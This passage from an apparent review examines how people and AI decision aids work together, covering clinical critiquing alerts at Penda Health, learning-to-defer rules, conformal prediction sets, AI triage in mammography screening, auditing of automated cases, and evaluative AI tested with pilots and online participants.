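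Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they rated a diagnosis or a treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher in the AI group. In both studies, then, the program improved what clinicians decided and wrote down, but neither study showed that patients recovered better as a result. The trial did not find the same increase in time, with a median consultation of 11 minutes in both groups.

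### False alarms and ignored alerts

A person who receives a false alarm can dismiss it and keep her correct answer, so false alarms do less harm in a critiquing system than under a reviewer who can block a correct step. But she can dismiss a justified alert just as easily. The formula for a reviewed step still applies, with the roles exchanged. In an example with invented rates, a clinician makes the right decision 70% of the time, and a program flags 60% of her wrong decisions and 20% of her right ones. She corrects half of the errors it flags and abandons one in 20 of the right decisions it flags. Out of 1,000 decisions, she corrects 90 and spoils 7, so her accuracy rises to 78%. If she corrected only a tenth of the flagged errors, her accuracy with the same program would be 71%.

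The rates also affect each other, because people pay less attention to alerts when many of them turn out not to matter, which is called alert fatigue. In the example, 56% of the alerts point to a real error. If the same program reviewed a clinician who was right 95% of the time, fewer than one alert in seven would do so, which means that more accurate clinicians have more reason to stop reading the alerts.

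Penda ran into this problem during testing. Red alerts appeared too often for missing details in a patient's history, and the company relaxed the threshold because acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked. For a time, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. Even in the finished version, the program's first response on at least one part of the visit was red in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% at the end.

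Clinicians ignored many of these alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the program's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red. It could do this for both groups because the program also ran, unseen, for clinicians without access. In the first weeks, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians every week and told each clinician how her rate compared with her peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

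The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of this change. But Penda had also made the program faster and improved its instructions during the first month, so the effects are hard to separate. The measure also has a weakness, since a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a sentence to her notes without changing the patient's treatment.

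Clinicians in the later trial received no additional incentives to use the program. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those must have involved advice the panel had rated as safe and appropriate, so bad advice cannot be the main reason clinicians departed from it. However, an appropriate alert can still seem unimportant to a busy clinician.

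In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the program produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen.

### Errors that the program misses or introduces

A critiquing system does not warn the user about a mistake that they both make. Korom and colleagues compared the program's last response on each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings, including visits in which the clinician never saw the response.

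| Part of the visit | Error rate after red | After yellow | After green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative about the history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about the choice of tests. The physicians found an error in about a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments that the program had marked green. Some of these may not have been errors, because the physicians often disagreed with one another. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt the claim in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. Newer models may miss fewer errors than GPT-4o did.

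Reports of patient harm contained clearer examples. In three cases in the AI group, the program failed to suggest a safer course when a clinician misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, or overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. In three other reports, from both groups, the program could not have helped because the clinician had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early. A program that works from the record cannot detect a symptom that nobody asked about, although it can prompt the clinician to ask.

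Criticism can also make a sound plan worse. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult, which commented only when the clinician clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians adopted the advice fully or partly in 67 of those visits (58%). Follow-up reviews found that no patients came to harm as a result.

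The clinicians' own first notes had raised safety concerns in 547 visits. The program's comments led them to remove or reduce a risk in only 118 visits. If the 118 improvements and 67 harmful changes were about equally serious, the program still did more good than harm. But clinicians were much more likely to adopt harmful advice than to fix a risk in their own plan. Doing the work first did not reliably protect them from bad comments, just as military planners in the Weasel experiment gave up better lists of their own.

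The program made some mistakes because it lacked local knowledge. It read the abbreviation "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A clinician who works in the city can easily spot these errors, but one who is unsure which drug to give would find it hard to reject a wrong suggestion.

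### Users who need to have an answer

Silverman and Wenig considered critiquing systems ideal for people who can produce their own solutions to a recurring problem. They distinguished two reasons why a competent person may overlook something. She may know that a fast heartbeat matters but fail to think of it, in which case a short reminder is enough. Or she may never have learned what a fast heartbeat can mean, in which case she needs teaching on the spot. In the second case, a reminder to check the heart helps little if she cannot recognise an abnormal sound.

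A beginner may have no plan to criticise, or one so far from workable that comments on its parts do not help. The technologists and clinical officers in these studies were all qualified, so the results provide little evidence about untrained people. They also provide little evidence about people who already outperform the program, since Penda's clinics had plenty of room to improve, with errors in more than half of the treatments.

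The user still does the whole task, so she should lose less skill than someone who only approves a machine's answers, and she may even learn from the comments. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and did not fall among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, though clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red response. A better test would be to switch the program off after some months and have physicians rate the clinicians' unaided work.

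She may also start to rely on the program to catch her mistakes. Penda's first design showed nothing when the model found no problem, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The company added the green tick so that they would carry on.

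## Dividing cases between person and machine

A critiquing system leaves the whole task to the person, so it may improve her work but does not reduce it. A deferral rule reduces her work because the machine decides some cases by itself and she never sees them. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, contrast this with oversight, in which a person looks at every case after the machine has handled it. Under deferral, either the machine or the person decides each case alone, so the result depends on how well the rule sorts the cases.

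### When the machine should abstain

The simplest rule compares the cost of a likely error with the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, asking a person costs c, and the machine's best answer has a probability p of being right. If the machine answers, its expected cost is 1 − p, so it should abstain when

1 − p > c

For example, if an insurer loses £200 whenever it settles a claim wrongly and pays an assessor £20 to review a claim, c is 0.1 and the machine should settle a claim only if it is at least 90% confident. An agent that stops to ask before it makes a payment can apply the same rule within a single task. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace research on such rules to Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases a machine declines. A related approach limits the share of cases the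 machine passes on, instead of setting a price for each review. If the assessors have time for 200 claims a week, the machine passes on the 200 it is least confident about.

The rule uses the same c for every case, as if the person were equally accurate on all of them. But if the assessor gets 20% of hard claims wrong, asking her about one costs £20 for her time plus an expected £40 for her errors. For those claims c is 0.3, and the machine should answer if it is at least 70% confident.

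### Learning where the person errs

Madras and colleagues proposed a method that takes the person's errors into account, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). The machine estimates p_M, the chance that its own answer is right, and p_E, the chance that the expert's would be. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the pair makes the fewest errors if the machine defers whenever p_E is at least as high as p_M. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general cost of asking, with a weight α on the expert's errors and a fixed charge β. The machine then defers when

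1 − p_M > α(1 − p_E) + β

For the insurer, α is 1 and β is 0.1. Suppose it receives 100 claims, 70 easy and 30 hard. The machine settles 98% of the easy claims correctly and 60% of the hard ones. The assessor, who makes slips in routine work, settles 90% of the easy claims correctly and 80% of the hard ones. By the formula, the machine should keep the easy claims and pass the hard ones to the assessor.

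| Who decides | Easy claims right (of 70) | Hard claims right (of 30) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 68.6 | 18 | 86.6 |
| Assessor alone | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Machine the easy claims, assessor the hard ones | 68.6 | 24 | 92.6 |

The assessor and the machine together do better than either alone, and the assessor reads only 30 claims. Neither has to detect the other's mistakes, which reviewers found difficult in the experiments on automation bias.

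Now suppose the assessor could settle only half of the hard claims correctly. A rule based on the machine's confidence would still send them to her, because that confidence is only 60%. The total would then fall to 83.6. A rule that also models the assessor would leave all 100 claims to the machine.

One way to build such a rule is to train the machine as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a machine too simple to learn two types of case may do badly on both if it trains on everything, even though it could learn one type well by leaving the other to an expert who handles it perfectly. They therefore add "defer" to the machine's possible answers and train it to choose among them all. Training rewards the correct answer and, if the expert was right about that case, also rewards deferring. On artificial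 data with two such groups, their method scored about six percentage points higher than comparing separate estimates.

They also tested it on small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. The simulated expert drew its answers from those of real people and was right 95.2% of the time. With their method, the machine kept 52% of the photographs and classified 99.2% of those correctly, and the pair reached 96.3%. With separate estimates, the machine kept 79% and classified 96.1% of those correctly, and the pair reached 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. Their method's gain over the expert alone was small, about one percentage point, but the expert had only about half the photographs to classify.

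These results assume that the designers have a record of the expert's decisions that shows her weaknesses. The expert may also have information that the machine lacks, such as what a claimant said on the telephone. The machine then has to predict when that information matters without having it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work on several experts, missing records of their decisions, limits on their workload and conditions that change over time.

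A division that raises accuracy can still treat some people worse. Mozannar and Sontag had a model and simulated experts label tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for the fairest expert. When the two divided the tweets by comparing confidence, the difference was 0.449, about twice that of the model alone. Mozannar and Sontag's method did not reduce the difference significantly. A fair expert does not guarantee a fair division, so an organisation has to measure fairness for the pair.

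### Prediction sets

Instead of passing on a whole case, a machine can rule out most of the options and let the person choose among the rest. A prediction set is a list of options that contains the correct one at a stated rate, called its coverage. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model that gives each option a probability. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure:

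1. Take n cases with known answers. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct answer from 1. A high result means that the model was far off.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold q.
3. For a new case, put every option with a probability above 1 − q into the set.

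With 99 known cases and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th result. If q is 0.85, every option with a probability above 15% goes into the set. If the model assigns a photograph probabilities of 60% for a chair, 25% for a stool and 10% for a table, the set is "chair, stool". As long as new cases resemble the known ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct answer, however poor the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

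Sterz and colleagues describe a strict version of this design. If the set contains only one option, the machine decides alone. Otherwise the person must choose from the set. Coverage then limits accuracy, because neither can give the right answer if the set omits it. But the restriction prevents the person from choosing options that the machine has rightly excluded, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that this made the pair more accurate on some tasks.

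Cresswell and colleagues tested a looser version in a randomised experiment. Participants recruited online did one of three tasks with no help, with the model's three most likely options, or with a conformal set. All of them could choose an answer outside the set.

| Task | Model's top answer correct | Coverage of the three-option set | Coverage of the conformal set | Average size of the conformal set |
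|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (20 options) | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in online comments (10 options) | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of name in a sentence (10 options) | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with three-option sets, even though their sets contained the correct answer slightly less often. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated the model's confidence. People were not always faster with sets than without help. Participants had 20 practice examples and saw the correct answer after each decision, so they had a good chance to learn how much to trust the sets. No group saw only the model's top answer, so the experiment does not show whether a set helps more than an ordinary recommendation.

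*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use such a set is underdefined. A set of two options with 90% coverage does not show which option is more likely. The 90% is also an average over all cases, not the chance that this particular set contains the answer. If 70 cases in 100 are easy and 30 are hard, the sets could contain the answer in 99% of the easy cases but only 70% of the hard ones, and overall coverage would still be about 90%. The person would be choosing mostly in the hard cases, where the sets are least reliable.

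### Referral in breast screening

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer examine hundreds of mammograms a week, and nearly all are normal. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a conference discusses it if either finds it suspicious. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated what would happen if an AI system took over part of one radiologist's work. The system scores each examination by how suspicious it looks. It classifies examinations that score below a low threshold as normal and those above a high threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to the radiologist.

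The researchers tested this on past examinations from two screening sites that were not involved in developing the system. The examinations included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, which the researchers weighted to match the real population.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

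The AI was worse than the radiologist on both measures, yet it improved the result because it outperformed her on the cases it was confident about. It correctly cleared 63% of the examinations as normal. Other thresholds could save the hospital more work but find fewer cancers, or the reverse.

The simulation combined the AI's decisions with those the radiologists had made years earlier, so it assumed they would read the remaining examinations the same way. It also left out cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, which makes the system, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

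In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) then followed the system's use at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every examination, but the system tagged some as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to reconsider. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while about the same share of women in each group had to return for more tests. The study was not randomised, and Vara also took part in it.

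### What MASAI tested

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had screening with AI and 52,872 had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

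*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the most recent results. Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the trial's detection and workload figures, which appeared in an earlier analysis of the same women.

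| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

The increase in detection was statistically significant, but the decrease in interval cancers was not. The interval cancer rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. That met the trial's requirement of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

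Because a radiologist read every examination, MASAI did not test whether the AI could safely decide any case alone. The AI group also had two changes, triage (sorting examinations into single and double reading) and marks on the images, and the trial did not separate their effects. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had a single reader. With the other 10% read twice, that makes 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, or 45% fewer, so triage accounts for nearly all of the reduction in workload.

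The additional cancers were more likely found because of the marks than because of triage. Triage took the second reader away from nine examinations in ten and added a reader to none. By itself, it should have left detection the same or lowered it, unless radiologists with less to read became more careful. Other studies also support the marks as the cause. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports on AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which single readers had AI support without triage between single and double reading. Detection was 13.8% higher with the support. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists could not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, an increase that could be due to chance. In Germany, 204 of the 1,679 cancers in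 the AI group were found after a radiologist accepted an alert.

These studies took place in different countries and compared different things, so the size of each effect remains uncertain. A trial could measure both effects by adding one group with triage alone and another with marks alone.

### When the machine is confidently wrong

Deferral protects people only from errors in cases that the program flags as uncertain. In a brittle failure, such as McCarthy's cholera case, the program gives no warning. A physician would at least see the recommendation under final review, but nobody would see it if the program decided high-confidence cases alone.

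The number of the insurer's 100 claims settled correctly depends on how well the machine recognises the hard ones. Suppose it recognises only 20 of the 30 hard claims and passes them to the assessor along with 7 easy ones. If it settles 6 of the other 10 hard claims correctly, the total is 90. But it may do worse on these claims because it failed to notice that they were hard. If it gets only 3 right, the total is 87, the same as when the assessor works alone, and no one checks the 7 it got wrong.

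The first safeguard is to check calibration. A machine is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. To test this, the insurer can collect past claims on which the machine was about 92% confident and count how many it decided correctly. If 920 in 1,000 were right, the threshold of 90% works as intended. If only 800 were right, the machine is overconfident, and the insurer should adjust the machine's confidence scores or raise the threshold. Cresswell and colleagues note that the scores of modern neural networks are not calibrated unless developers take extra steps.

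High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on rare cases. The machine may be right on 97% of common claims and 50% of a rare type, and still average 92%. Leibig and colleagues therefore compared results across breast densities, tumour sizes, screening sites and makes of equipment. With referral, the share of cancers found did not fall significantly in any of these groups, although it did in some when the AI worked alone.

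Calibration also holds only for cases like those in the test, and the guarantee of conformal prediction likewise depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Punzi and colleagues list changes in the data among the things overseers should monitor. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that outside researchers tested after hospitals had started using it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher risk score only 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Routine use had not revealed that its risk estimates were unreliable.

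A new version of the software can also change the division. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the program used in MASAI on the same kind of past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these would have had a single reader. Some were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them all.

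Some unfamiliar cases are easy to recognise without relying on the machine's confidence. About 12% of Leibig's examinations came from equipment makers that the evaluation did not cover. A hospital could send all such examinations to a radiologist, whatever their score, but this works only for differences someone has anticipated.

### Auditing the automated cases

An organisation can discover other confident errors by having people decide a random sample of the cases that the machine has settled. The sample has to include cases with very high confidence. If people see only the cases the machine refers to them, they learn how it performs only when its confidence is low. The audit also measures how well people handle the cases they no longer see. Whoever sets the deferral rule needs this information if the accuracy of the people or the machine may have changed.

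Small audits can rule out only frequent errors. If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases a month, and a person checks 300 of them and finds no errors. The error rate could still be 1%, or 100 errors a month.

Serious errors are often rarer than that. In the German study, the AI tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of these women, or one in about 5,800. An audit of a few hundred examinations would almost certainly find none. Follow-up is more informative, which is why interval cancers are an important measure. They also include cancers that an auditor would have missed. But the results take years, and the hospital may have changed the software by then.

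Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly disagree with 2% of correct decisions, they will report about six errors in a sample of 300 even if there are none, so someone else should examine each disagreement. Auditors should also decide without seeing the machine's answer. Among examinations that the German AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the 154,891 where at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 2.3 per 10,000 in the 107,164 where none used it for the report. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but this is weak evidence, because the groups had only 20 and 25 cancers and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI.

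### The cases that are left for people

Deferral changes which cases a person sees as well as how many. In the photograph experiment, the simulated expert was right about 95% of the time overall, but Mozannar and Sontag's figures imply about 93% on the photographs the machine passed on. Accuracy was lower on these because the machine had kept the photographs that were easier to classify. A manager who compared the two scores without considering difficulty would wrongly conclude that the expert's work had deteriorated.

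The time saved may also be less than the number of cases suggests. In Germany, the AI tagged 59% of the examinations in its group as normal, and these took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 seconds for the others. Removing them would have saved about 46% of the reading time. Cutting the radiologists' hours by 59% would therefore leave them too little time for the harder examinations.

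Dividing cases can also change the proportion with a problem among those the person sees. Cancer occurred in 6.4 of every 1,000 women in the German AI group, but in about 16 of every 1,000 whose examinations the AI had not tagged as normal. A radiologist who read only these examinations should be readier to suspect cancer, but Meyer and Kuchar's review showed that people tend to adjust too little. Leibig's design partly avoids this problem because the AI also takes the most suspicious examinations, which leaves the radiologist with about the usual proportion of cancers.

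A simulation with fixed human answers cannot show how people respond to a steady supply of difficult cases. They may become more alert because every case needs thought, or tire sooner without routine cases in between. They may also lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. Random audits would at least give them some ordinary cases to read.

### When people choose what to delegate

In the designs described so far, the machine divides the cases, but the person can also divide them, as in Lehner's probability model, where the user chooses when to consult the program. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how well people make such choices.

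Their 611 participants played farmers who had to predict how much water two invented crops would need. They received a simple rule that made good predictions possible for one crop, but had to work out their own rule for the other, which was harder. They could delegate either prediction to an AI system. Depending on the group, the AI gave the best possible predictions for both crops or made systematic errors on one of them.

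Participants let the AI's accuracy on one crop influence whether they delegated the other, although it was irrelevant to that decision. When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people delegated the easy one less often, even though the AI still predicted it as well as anyone could. Errors on the easy crop, however, could make people more willing to delegate the hard one. There was also moderate evidence that people delegated the hard crop more readily to an AI with frequent small errors than to one with rare large ones.

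The AI outperformed almost every participant on both crops, even where it made systematic errors, so most people would have done best to delegate everything. The experiment was therefore more a test of whether people would accept a better predictor than of whether they could divide work according to different strengths. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged their own ability or the difficulty of a task, and suggest that letting the AI do the delegating may help.

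Convenience also influences such choices. Some of the German radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. The AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and colleagues at the conference could not easily see notes made in a different program. Of the examinations that radiologists read without the AI viewer, the AI classified 3,140 as highly suspicious, but no alert could appear if a radiologist judged one of them normal.

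## Showing evidence and options instead of a recommendation

A prediction set gives the person a short list to choose from. Other designs leave the whole decision to her and help with the work leading up to it, as Woods urged in the 1980s. Fischer and Reeves (1992), in *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, wanted people and programs to work on problems together. MYCIN, by contrast, asked its user many questions and then returned an answer. In the shared approach, the person would contribute common sense and goals, while the program kept track of details, checked consistency and hid irrelevant information. If the program failed, she would already be working on the problem and could step in.

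A system can help by organising the data. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool by Lindvall and others that takes pathologists to the parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without revealing how it classified them. The designers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the flagged regions can be fairly sure there is none elsewhere.

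A program can also predict the consequences of an option the person proposes, as when the flight-planning program calculated the fuel and arrival time for a route the pilot had sketched. Or it can list the evidence for and against each possible answer.

### Miller's evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, turned this last idea into a general proposal called evaluative AI. He introduces it with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always gives you an opinion about the right answer, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked an audience which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster, though the names may have influenced the result.

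A program modelled on Prudence may first narrow down the possible answers, which Miller calls hypotheses. The user picks one to examine, and the program shows her the evidence for and against it. She can then examine another hypothesis, compare two, or decide. A critiquing system also responds to the user's own ideas, but it usually comments only on apparent errors.

Miller bases the argument on research into how experts make decisions. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, experts use intuition to reduce a problem to a few likely explanations and then look for evidence about each. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The most successful trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

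In Miller's view, a recommendation interferes with this process because the user now has to work out whether the program is right as well as what is wrong with the patient. Explanations usually help her only with judging the program's answer, by justifying it. If she disagrees with the answer, they offer little help in exploring an alternative.

### One skin lesion, two displays

Miller illustrates his proposal with a program for diagnosing skin lesions. In a similar, invented case, a doctor examines a dark spot on a patient's back, which is in fact a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The program has narrowed the diagnosis to melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a cancer that rarely spreads) and benign keratosis (a harmless growth). But the harmless growths in its training photographs happened to be on hairy skin, so it treats hair as strong evidence that a spot is harmless.

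Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate the weight of a finding as

weight = log (P(finding | this diagnosis) / P(finding | any of the other diagnoses))

With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 means that the finding is twice as likely under this diagnosis as under the others, and −1 means that it is half as likely. The program's weights are:

| Finding | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Benign keratosis |
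|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric shape | +2.0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Recent change of colour | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Waxy surface | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Dense hair | −2.2 | −2.2 | +3.0 |
| Total | +0.2 | −4.7 | +2.1 |

In the first version, the doctor sees only the recommendation "benign keratosis, 64%". If she accepts it, the patient goes home with a melanoma, and if she doubts it, she has to start the diagnosis again without help.

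In the second version, she sees the table without the totals. She knows hair has nothing to do with the diagnosis and ignores that row. The remaining weights add to +2.4 for melanoma and −0.9 for keratosis, so the evidence now favours melanoma, the correct diagnosis. An explanation attached to the recommendation might also have mentioned the hair, but it would not have shown her how strong the case for melanoma was without it.

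The table helps because it makes the error visible and the doctor knows enough to recognise it. If the program had wrongly learned that colour changes are equally common in all three conditions, the row would contain three zeros, and only a doctor who knew the true frequencies would object. If the program had wrongly ruled out melanoma at the start, the table would compare only incorrect diagnoses, and the doctor could study it carefully and become more confident in one of them.

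*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that shows evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses. Kornowicz (2024) reports in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that the tool's developers had not tested it with users by late 2024.

### Pilots who have to land somewhere else

Airline pilots sometimes have to divert to another airport because of a technical fault, a sick passenger or a closed runway. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes interviews with eight pilots about two prototypes to help with this decision. One recommended up to three airports in an emergency. The other ran throughout the flight and gave hints about possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, without recommending any.

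The interviews showed that the decision begins long before an emergency. Pilots constantly track the conditions around them and maintain a plan B. They said they would not trust an AI system blindly, but did not want to keep checking whether it was right.

Zhang and six colleagues then compared the two approaches in the experiment reported in *Beyond Recommendations*. The 32 professional pilots, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, used a flight simulator with a tablet beside it. They were divided equally among four versions of the program:

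- Information only: a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flight times and fuel, available once an emergency began.
- Recommendations: the same table, ranked by the program in an emergency, with up to three airports recommended.
- Continuous hints: the table throughout the flight, with possible problems in yellow or red and no recommendations.
- Hints, then recommendations: continuous hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

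Each pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic and the closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing. In the first two scenarios, nearly everyone chose the same airport whichever version they had, so those scenarios provide little evidence about the quality of decisions.

The Hamburg scenario was designed to make the program's recommendation misleading. The program recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting there and the airport was filling up. The program did not take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table.

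| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and information alone was statistically significant. The most relevant comparison for this design is between recommendations and continuous hints, where the counts were six pilots and four, respectively. If the two were equally risky, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

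The second column better measures whether pilots thought beyond the program, because two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover when given only information did so for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer. On this measure, hints followed by recommendations did as well as information alone. This fits Zhang and colleagues' idea that a recommendation does less harm if the pilot has already been thinking about the options, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

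Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with information only, although the gain for recommendations alone narrowly missed statistical significance. During the medical emergency, pilots who had hints and then a recommendation were 82 seconds faster than those who had only the recommendation, a difference that also narrowly missed significance. Several had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. But timing started only when a pilot opened the program or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out the attention that pilots with hints had already given the display.

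In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the program's greatest benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations useful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

From these studies, Zhang developed process-oriented support. The program should help with whatever makes the decision difficult, let the user adjust what it does, and offer a recommendation, if at all, only towards the end. Evaluative AI is a special case for decisions in which the main difficulty is comparing hypotheses, whereas these pilots' main difficulty was collecting the information in time.

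### Tests with house prices, incomes and word puzzles

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with 302 people recruited online, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. The AI was right about six of the 12 houses.

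| Measure | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures the gap between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and it took no extra time. A third group saw the evidence for the AI's prediction without learning which price it referred to. They disagreed with the AI on 41% of the houses it got right, probably because they found the evidence hard to interpret.

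Kornowicz obtained a less favourable result with 375 people in Germany. They read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The cases came from a pool of 20 individuals, and the AI was right about 15 of them.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
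| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

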